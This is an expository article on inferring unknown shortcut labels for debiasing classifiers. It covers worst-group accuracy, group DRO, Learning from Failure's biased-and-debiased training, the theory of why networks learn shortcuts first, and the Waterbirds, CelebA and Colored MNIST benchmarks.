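# Inferring unknown shortcut labels for debiasing: Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and related methods

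## Shortcuts, hidden groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on one can score well on ordinary tests but fail on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. The most direct remedies require a person to record the shortcut's value for every training example. Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and related methods instead infer this information, imperfectly, from the behaviour of a first model and use it to train a second.

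The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. A rule that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right.

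*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by minimising its average loss. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but only 72.6% on waterbirds photographed on land. The table lists the paper's accuracies beside the image counts from *SAGE* (2026).

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy after ordinary training |
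|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |

The average is so high partly because of how researchers compute it. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare combinations would have enough images to measure. But they weight the four accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, where the rare combinations make up only a small fraction. Weighted by the groups' shares of the test set instead, the same four accuracies average about 86%.

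The 72.6% also depends heavily on training choices. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% by training to convergence with default settings, and 6.7% by stopping after a single pass through the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reached 85.5% with the same ordinary objective after trying 50 combinations of settings. The size of any improvement over ordinary training therefore depends a good deal on which ordinary training result is used for comparison.

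### Definitions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature such a rule uses, such as the background in Waterbirds. Other papers call that feature a bias or a spurious attribute. "Bias" is the more ambiguous term. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that some used it for a model's uneven performance across demographic groups and others for the dependence of its predictions on some attribute. Research on shortcuts studies this dependence, but usually measures uneven performance across groups.

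A group consists of all examples that share a class label $y$ and a shortcut value $a$. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule based only on the shortcut classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are bias-aligned, and the other 240 training images are bias-conflicting.

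Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With $n$ training examples, ERM looks for the parameters that minimise the average

$$\frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}.$$

Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of the total. Worst-group accuracy ignores the sizes of the groups and reports only the lowest score among them:

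$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g} \; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and $g$ runs over the groups.

### Group DRO as the reference point

If every training example carries a group label, one can train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), in the form Sagawa and colleagues gave it, replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups:

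$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average of the losses $\ell_i(\theta)$ over the training examples in group $g$ alone. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Each example then moves the model's parameters in proportion to the current weight of its group.

Group DRO alone achieves little with a large network, because the network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, and the maximum is no different from the average. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy for ERM and group DRO under default settings. A strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every example, raised group DRO to 86.7% and lowered ERM to 37.8%. With further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds.

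Group DRO also does more than give rare groups a fixed extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested fixed weighting by using the true group labels to sample each group equally often. This came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (83.3%), but on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. Even with perfect group labels, a method can therefore do poorly if its second stage of training uses them crudely.

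Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an oracle because it uses the group labels that label-free methods must infer. On Waterbirds, ERM reaches 72.6% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reaches 91.4%, and researchers commonly judge a method by how much of this 18.8-point gap it closes. A label-free method can still score higher than group DRO. On a dataset of coloured digits where 99% of the training examples were bias-aligned, Nam and colleagues measured 74.0% for Learning from Failure and 71.3% for group DRO. These figures are accuracy averaged evenly over all combinations of digit and colour, which is not what group DRO optimises.

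### What group labels cost

For some datasets, shortcut labels take little work to obtain. A word search finds the negations in MultiNLI, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves. CivilComments, a collection of online comments marked as toxic or not, is more typical. Its shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, and an annotator has to check each comment for eight identities. Idrissi and colleagues count about 269,000 training comments, so this requires more than two million yes-or-no judgements, in addition to the toxicity labels.

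Knowing which shortcut to label is a bigger obstacle than the cost of labelling. Annotators can be asked "is the background water?" only if someone already suspects that the background matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even labelling a small validation set requires a practitioner who knows what the spurious correlations are. Finding them can take a research project of its own. Nam and colleagues give the example of the discovery that image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape, for which researchers had to synthesise a special set of images.

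*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes causal cues, such as the body of a car, from spurious ones, such as the highway behind it, and notes that inputs and labels may not reveal which cue a model should use. If both cues fit the labels, the preference for one has to come from outside the data. Every method that infers shortcut labels therefore makes some assumption, most often that the shortcut is the easier cue to learn.

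Group DRO still helps when the suspected shortcut is only partly right. Sagawa and colleagues reran it on CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, but replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. However, someone would only think to use lipstick if they already suspected gender.

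### The single-shortcut benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets, each with one designated shortcut. These datasets remain in use. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) evaluates on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a coloured version of MNIST.

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training images, with bird type as the label and background as the shortcut.
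- **CelebA** has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or not blond, the shortcut is gender, and blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The label says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody", "nothing") in the second sentence.
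- **CivilComments** has toxicity as the label and mentions of eight demographic identities as the shortcut. One comment can mention several identities, so its 16 groups overlap.
- **Colored MNIST** has 60,000 handwritten digits, in the version by Nam and colleagues. Each of the ten digits has its own colour, which between 95% and 99.5% of its training images share; the rest take one of the other nine.
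- **Corrupted CIFAR-10** applies the same design to 50,000 small photographs in ten object classes, with a type of image corruption such as fog, snow or pixelation in place of colour.

Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies for the first four. They took the group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Benchmark | ERM's worst group, share of training data | ERM average | ERM worst-group | Group DRO worst-group |
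|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 97.3% | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 82.4% | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |

The group DRO figure for CivilComments is a weaker reference than the others. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

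These datasets fit the Waterbirds pattern to different degrees. In CelebA, only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so no rule based on gender alone can beat answering "not blond" every time. Dark-haired women are usually counted as bias-conflicting, even though they are the largest group in the data. In MultiNLI, only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, though 76% of those pairs are contradictions. The correlation is weak in CivilComments, where 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) classes both text datasets under attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, rather than under spurious correlation. Methods designed to find a dominant shortcut have less to find in these two datasets.

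Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are artificial but much harsher tests. At the 99.5% setting, Colored MNIST contains about 300 bias-conflicting digits, spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour. Papers usually report accuracy on these two datasets using a test set where every combination is equally common, or only the bias-conflicting part of it, so the results are not comparable with worst-group figures. At the 99% setting, Nam and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.3% for ordinary training on Colored MNIST and 22.7% on one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

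### Three levels of label access

Two methods that both claim to need no group labels may still use very different amounts of information. Yang and colleagues separate three settings:

1. **Group labels in training and validation.** Group DRO belongs here.
2. **Group labels in validation only.** The training set has class labels alone, but a smaller, separate set with group labels serves to choose the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. Liu and colleagues ran both Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure this way.
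3. **No group labels at all.** Settings must be chosen by some other criterion, such as accuracy on the worst class.

The middle setting, with group labels only on the validation set, helps methods more than it seems to. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. The Waterbirds validation set is especially helpful because it is balanced between backgrounds. It holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warned that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder and noisier. Some methods also train on the validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) places deep feature reweighting in the validation-only tier beside Just Train Twice, although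 deep feature reweighting fits the network's final layer on the group-labelled validation images.

### Infer, then retrain

Most methods that do without training group labels have two steps. The first trains a model, either normally or in a way that deliberately exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut, and uses its errors, losses, predictions or internal features to infer which examples conflict with the shortcut. The second trains another model, or only a new final layer, with more weight on those examples; some methods instead sort the examples into inferred groups and apply group DRO. Just Train Twice runs the steps in sequence and upweights the examples the first model got wrong, while Learning from Failure trains its two models simultaneously. Either way, the training data must already contain bias-conflicting examples, since reweighting cannot supply missing ones. In *Automated Background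 Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO scored 82.2% worst-group accuracy when trained on the full Waterbirds training set and 27.6% when trained without its 240 bias-conflicting images.

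## Why a model's early mistakes can reveal its shortcut

A first model's mistakes can stand in for missing shortcut labels only if the shortcut causes those mistakes. All these methods therefore assume that a network learns the shortcut before the intended feature. If it does, then at some stage in training the network classifies mostly by the shortcut, and most of its mistakes are on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

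### Malignant and benign bias

A strong correlation in the training data is not enough to make a network rely on a shortcut. Nam and colleagues showed this on Colored MNIST at the 99% setting, where ordinary training reached only 50.34% accuracy at naming the digit, compared with 96.41% when the training data lacked the correlation. When the network instead had to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, the correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% without it. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.00% to 22.72%, but accuracy at naming the corruption only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

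Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on an unbiased test set than training on unbiased data, and benign if it does not. They argue that a bias is malignant when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, as colour is easier to learn than the shape of a digit. The role swap fits this explanation but does not test it independently, because the only evidence that colour is easier is that the network ended up using it.

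The training loss shows the order of learning more directly. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples first rises, presumably because the network is growing more confident in the wrong answer, and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. The gap under a malignant bias is widest early in training, so a method that exploits it must either stop training the first model early or keep that model relying on what it learned first.

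### How much of the error set conflicts with the shortcut

The purity of the error set depends on how faithfully the first model follows the shortcut. Garg and colleagues derive the relationship for two classes and a shortcut with two values. Let $r$ be the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, and let $e$ be the rate at which the first model's prediction departs from the one the shortcut suggests. The model can make two kinds of error:

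- It gets a bias-aligned example wrong when it departs from the shortcut. These errors make up a share $e\,r$ of the training data.
- It gets a bias-conflicting example wrong when it follows the shortcut. These errors make up a share $(1-e)(1-r)$.

By Bayes' rule, the share of bias-conflicting examples in the error set is

$$P(\text{conflicting} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-e)(1-r)}{e\,r + (1-e)(1-r)}.$$

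For Waterbirds, $r = 0.95$. If the model departs from the shortcut 2% of the time, the numerator is $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$ and the other term is $0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.019$, so about 72% of the errors are bias-conflicting. That is 14 times their 5% share of the data. The error set loses its purity quickly as $e$ grows:

| Departure rate $e$ | Error set, share of training data | Bias-conflicting share of error set |
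|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 6.8% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 14.0% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 23.0% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 5% |

The share is exactly half when $e = 1 - r$, and once $e$ reaches 0.5, the errors no longer help identify bias-conflicting examples. A stronger correlation also makes these examples harder to identify if $e$ stays the same. With $r = 0.995$ and $e = 0.02$, only 20% of the errors are bias-conflicting, because so few examples are.

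The derivation applies the same $e$ to both kinds of example, which is probably too simple. A network that has begun to learn the shape of birds will predict against the background mostly when shape and background disagree. Suppose it does so on 2% of the bias-aligned images and half of the bias-conflicting ones. Then 57% of the errors are bias-conflicting, and the error set misses half of the bias-conflicting images it should contain.

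For more than two classes, Garg and colleagues replace $r$ with the share of a class that has its most common shortcut value. They find that the error set is still enriched if this share exceeds one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for the ten digits of Colored MNIST. They use this result to justify their neural classification trees, which split each class into the examples the model classified correctly and those it didn't.

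### Why the shortcut comes first

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain the order of learning. For a network with one output, the NTK is a matrix $K$ with an entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry is the inner product of the output's gradients on the two examples, so it measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other.

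In a very wide network, $K$ stays almost constant during training. If the outputs start at zero and the loss is the squared error, the remaining error along each eigenvector $v_i$ of $K$ shrinks independently:

$$\langle v_i,\, y - f_t \rangle = \exp(-\eta \lambda_i t)\,\langle v_i,\, y \rangle.$$

Here $y$ is the vector of labels, $f_t$ is the vector of outputs at time $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of the eigenvector $v_i$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs over the training set, such as "positive on water, negative on land". If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network learns it ten times as fast. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to new inputs, and the network learns the top eigenfunctions, those with the largest eigenvalues, first.

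To find out which patterns these are, Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network on data that falls into clusters. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has centre $\mu_k$. Let $s$ be the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the direction towards cluster $k$ has eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = s + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

Bias-aligned clusters hold most of the data, so for centres of similar length the network learns their directions fastest. The imbalance also survives training. In the fully trained network, the direction towards cluster $k$ has a weight of size

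$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{s + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

With centres of length 1 and $s = 0.1$, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. With no variance within clusters, both weights would be 1. This helps explain why a network can fit its few bias-conflicting training examples and still fail on new ones.

Lim and colleagues also define a measure of how easy a feature is to learn, which they call availability. If $g$ lists the labels, $+1$ or $-1$, that a rule based on the feature would assign to the training examples, its availability is

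$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g \rVert^2 \, \lVert K \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. Availability is high when $g$ lines up with the top eigenvectors. A separate measure, predictability, is how well $g$ agrees with the true labels. A typical shortcut has lower predictability than the true labels but higher availability. In a version of MNIST where a small patch in the corner was the shortcut, its availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels wide. A stronger correlation with the label raised availability too.

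The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues built the shortcut rule from the trained network's predictions. The rule labels an image "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water, so it depends on both the bird and the background. After 1,000 training steps with the usual cross-entropy loss, this rule's availability exceeded that of the true labels by only 0.015 on average over five runs, with a spread of 0.045. On their two-class version of Colored MNIST, where the rule used colour alone, the difference was 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

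Which feature a network learns first also depends on its pretraining. Lim and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs on images where 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network was trained from scratch, the shortcut was more available than the true label, and the network relied on it. When it was first pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the network relied mostly on that.

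Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use the same kernel approximation to state when the shortcut wins. If $\beta_s$ is the strength of the shortcut and $\beta_c$ that of the intended feature, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start when

$$\beta_s (2r - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The shortcut must be twice as strong as the intended feature at $r = 0.75$, but only 1.11 times as strong at $r = 0.95$. When this condition holds, the expected loss is, for an initial period, below $\log 2$, the loss of an even guess, on every bias-aligned example and above it on every bias-conflicting one. Fazla and Hashemi do not define how to measure the two strengths, so nobody can check the condition on a real dataset in advance. However, while training a network on Waterbirds, they tested it separately on cut-out birds and cut-out backgrounds,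 and its outputs settled much faster for the backgrounds.

A constant kernel cannot describe a network that develops new features as it trains. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a comparable result for a two-layer network that develops such features. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function), so neither value alone reveals the label. The third value is the shortcut and matches the label with probability $r$.

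Early in training, the network's weights on both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with $d$. The network soon fits the bias-aligned examples so confidently that they produce almost no further gradient, and the weights on the intended feature stop growing. If the bias-conflicting share is well below $1/\log d$, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. In the formula above, $e$ is then close to zero, and the error set contains almost exactly the bias-conflicting examples.

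### Where the assumption fails

The error set is less useful when bias-conflicting examples are more common. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough share of them, the network began to pick up XOR around step 500 and eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. It had not forgotten the shortcut, but its errors no longer revealed it. In a simplified version with a single neuron, the intended feature catches up at the rate

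$$R = 2r(1-r)\log\frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 0.40 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.09 at $r = 0.99$. The period in which errors are informative is thus roughly four times as long with the stronger correlation. A large network can also end that period by memorising the bias-conflicting training examples without learning the intended feature at all. An error set collected after the network has fitted everything is empty.

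Some shortcuts do harm without being clearly easier to learn. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial datasets that let them set the complexity of the shortcut and the intended feature separately. When the shortcut was a parity (a product of $\pm 1$ values) of 4 values and the intended feature was a parity of 10, the network learned the shortcut well before the intended feature. They then used staircase functions, in which each term multiplies the previous one by one more value, so that learning the simple terms helps with the complex ones. The network learned both of these features at the same time, even though the shortcut had 7 terms and the intended feature had 14.

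With such an overlap, the first model's errors come from incomplete versions of both features. Qiu and colleagues give an example where methods that rely on early learning fail completely. They also argue that staircase functions resemble real data more closely than parities do, which would make the overlap common. A shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature still slowed the learning of that feature substantially, so even the cases that are hardest to detect can be harmful.

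Mislabelled examples can cause early errors much like those on bias-conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves with earlier findings that networks fit randomly labelled examples late in training. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" produces the same early error as a real waterbird on land. Suppose 95% of the images in a two-class dataset are bias-aligned, 5% of all labels are then flipped at random, and the first model follows the shortcut perfectly. Correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and mislabelled bias-aligned ones each make up 4.75% of the data, so half of the error set is mislabelled. Training a second model with more weight on the error set would also put more weight on these wrong labels.

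Some errors come from examples that are intrinsically hard, such as a blurred or unusual bird on its usual background. This may be a minor problem early in training. Fazla and Hashemi found that removing the background from Waterbirds images considerably changed a common loss-based difficulty score, and that an ordinary bird could score as harder than an unusual one because of its background. Their theory also predicts that early losses depend mainly on the shortcut. As the network fits the ordinary bias-conflicting examples, hard and mislabelled ones probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

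Rare classes can hide a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with the birds 40% smaller. The network first learned to predict "landbird" for every image, because most of the images show landbirds. It learned the background later, and the background's availability stayed below that of the true labels throughout training. Yet the final predictions matched the background better than they matched the true labels, so availability did not reveal the most important shortcut.

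Early errors would have missed it as well. With the original Waterbirds counts, a model that always answers "landbird" gets all 1,113 waterbirds wrong. Only 56 of them (5%) are on land, and bias-conflicting images make up the same share of the whole training set. None of the 184 landbirds on water are among the errors. Two real shortcuts can cause a similar problem, since a network may learn them at different times, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

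### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can avoid these failures by dropping the assumption and relying on the data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this with a general theorem and illustrate it with a small example. Each image shows a digit shape, 0 or 1, in one of two colours, and has a label that is also 0 or 1. Code the colours as 0 and 1 as well, so that each cue either matches the label or does not:

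| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches label** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **Shape does not match** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly this table:

- **Shape is the intended feature.** The label follows the shape 75% of the time everywhere. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, which averages to 85%.
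- **Colour is the intended feature.** The label follows the colour 85% of the time everywhere. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%.

Pooled images and labels alone cannot show which process produced them, no matter how many examples there are. Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested on new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared Learning from Failure with EIIL, which infers environments from a first model, and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment. They gave IRM the true environments.

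| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets, which was correct in only one of them. Learning from Failure relied on colour in both, even though it was designed to avoid easy shortcuts like colour. One possible reason is that a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, which acts as heavy label noise.

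The theorem by Lin and colleagues covers data pooled from several environments when the learner sees only inputs and labels. It defines the intended features as the direct causes of the label and requires the shortcut to be related to the label. It shows that for any such data, another process generates the same distribution but has different intended features, which include some of the original shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* cites this result when it calls mitigating shortcuts impossible "without any inductive biases", which the theorem supports. Elsewhere it cites the result to call inferring shortcut labels impossible outright. That claim is too strong, because assuming that the shortcut is the easier feature is enough to choose between the two processes, and the choice is correct whenever the assumption is true.

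Extra information about each example can replace such an assumption. Lin and colleagues use variables such as the time or location of a photograph to divide the data into environments, and prove that their method needs two conditions. First, once the intended features are known, the environment must provide no further information about the label. Second, for every shortcut, some division of the data must change the shortcut's relation to the label. Environments computed freely from the inputs and labels can violate the first condition, and Lin and colleagues argue that EIIL does so by learning a separate weight for each example.

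In a test on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, the method used other facial attributes as the extra information. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6% and Learning from Failure 44.4%.

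## Learning from Failure: training a biased and a debiased model together

Learning from Failure prolongs the early stage of training, when a network's losses best separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues give the first model a loss that keeps it relying on whatever it learned first, and they train a second, debiased model alongside it. Each training step has four parts:

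1. Draw a minibatch of training examples (256 images in their experiments).
2. Update the first model with the generalised cross-entropy loss, which favours examples that this model already gets right.
3. Compare the two models' losses on each example and turn the comparison into a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Update the second model with ordinary cross-entropy loss, multiplied by these weights.

The first model serves only to produce the weights. After training, the second model alone classifies new images.

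### A loss that exaggerates the shortcut

Let $p$ be the probability that the first model gives to the correct class. The usual cross-entropy loss (CE) is $-\log p$. The generalised cross-entropy loss (GCE) is

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, GCE approaches cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. Nam and colleagues use $q = 0.7$. The derivative with respect to $p$ shows what the change does:

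$$\frac{d\,\text{GCE}}{dp} = -p^{q-1} = p^q \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{p}\right) = p^q \, \frac{d\,\text{CE}}{dp}.$$

By the chain rule, the same factor applies to the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^q \, \frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.99$ keeps 99% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one with $p = 0.05$ keeps only 12%.

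This matters because cross-entropy gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. Its gradient on the network's score for the correct class has size $1 - p$. With 99 bias-aligned examples at $p = 0.99$ and one bias-conflicting example at $p = 0.05$, the aligned examples contribute 0.99 in total and the conflicting example contributes 0.95, so the network soon begins to fit the conflicting example. Under GCE, the contributions are 0.98 and 0.12, and the network relies on the shortcut for much longer.

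Nam and colleagues borrowed the GCE loss from work on wrongly labelled data, where ignoring examples that contradict an easy pattern helps the network. In Learning from Failure, the ignored examples have correct labels. The loss doesn't refer to the shortcut, so if the intended feature were easier to learn, GCE would exaggerate the model's reliance on that feature instead.

### Weighting the second model's examples

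Write $\text{CE}_B$ for the first (biased) model's cross-entropy loss on an example and $\text{CE}_D$ for the second (debiased) model's. The example's weight is

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B + \text{CE}_D}.$$

Both models start close to guessing, so all weights start near 0.5. Later in training, the first model might assign a probability of 0.99 to the true class of a bias-aligned example, and the second model 0.70. The losses are 0.010 and 0.357, so $W = 0.010/0.367 \approx 0.03$. For a bias-conflicting example, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.30. The losses are then 3.00 and 1.20, so $W = 3.00/4.20 \approx 0.71$.

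If 99% of the examples are like the first and 1% are like the second, the bias-aligned examples would outweigh the others by 42 to 1 in an unweighted gradient, but only by about 1.6 to 1 with the weights.

The weights also change as the second model learns. In the table, the first model's probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.05 while the second model's vary.

| Second model's probability for the true class | $W$, bias-aligned | $W$, bias-conflicting | Ratio |
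|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.71 | 86 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |

Both weights rise, because $W$ depends on the first model's loss relative to the second's. Training therefore emphasizes bias-conflicting examples most while the second model still has a high loss on them. A bias-aligned example's weight returns to one half once both models fit it equally well, but by then its loss is almost zero. Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each example's losses to keep them from jumping between steps.

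### The original experiments

Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned images in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 95% to 99.5%. All figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over three runs, on test images where every combination of class and shortcut was equally common.

| Bias-aligned share | MNIST, ERM | MNIST, Learning from Failure | MNIST, group DRO | CIFAR, ERM | CIFAR, Learning from Failure | CIFAR, group DRO |
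|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
| 98% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 | 30.21 | 49.43 | 40.19 |
| 99% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
| 99.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |

Learning from Failure is much more accurate than ERM at every setting, but the correlation still lowers its accuracy substantially. At the 99% setting on Corrupted CIFAR-10, it reaches 41.37%, about half of the 80.00% reached without the correlation.

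On CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, Learning from Failure raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 70.25% to 84.24% for blond hair, close to group DRO's 85.43%. For heavy makeup, it raised the average only from 62.00% to 66.20%. Group DRO had a lower average for heavy makeup (64.88%) but was more accurate on the bias-conflicting faces, with 50.24% compared with 45.48% for Learning from Failure.

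For a more realistic test, Nam and colleagues built the Biased Action Recognition dataset (BAR), with 1,941 training and 654 test photographs of six actions. Crowd workers put an image in the training set if it showed the action in its typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or pole vaulting against the sky, and in the test set otherwise. ERM averaged 51.85% accuracy on the test set, and Learning from Failure averaged 62.98%.

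This result is hard to explain by the method's own logic, since the BAR training set should contain no bias-conflicting images to upweight. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra training on difficult images. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a version of BAR with a fixed share of bias-conflicting training images, and the gain disappeared. With a 1% share, ERM scored 70.55% and Learning from Failure 70.16%; with 5%, the scores were 82.53% and 82.95%.

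Two ablations by Nam and colleagues show that both the GCE loss and the example weights matter. When they trained the first model with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, the second model's accuracy on Colored MNIST at the 99% setting fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than ERM. The cross-entropy model had partly learned the digits, so its losses no longer distinguished the bias-conflicting images. In the other ablation, they kept the biased model but replaced the weights with a rule from an earlier method, RUBi, which uses the biased model's output to mask the other model's predictions, and accuracy was 52.41%.

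### Where the procedure is fragile

Because the two models train together, any change in the first immediately changes the example weights used to train the second. If the first model memorises the bias-conflicting example above, its probability for the true class might rise from 0.05 to 0.90 while the second model's is still 0.30. The example's weight would then drop from 0.71 to 0.08 before the second model has learned it. GCE slows such memorisation but cannot rule it out, because $p^q$ is never zero.

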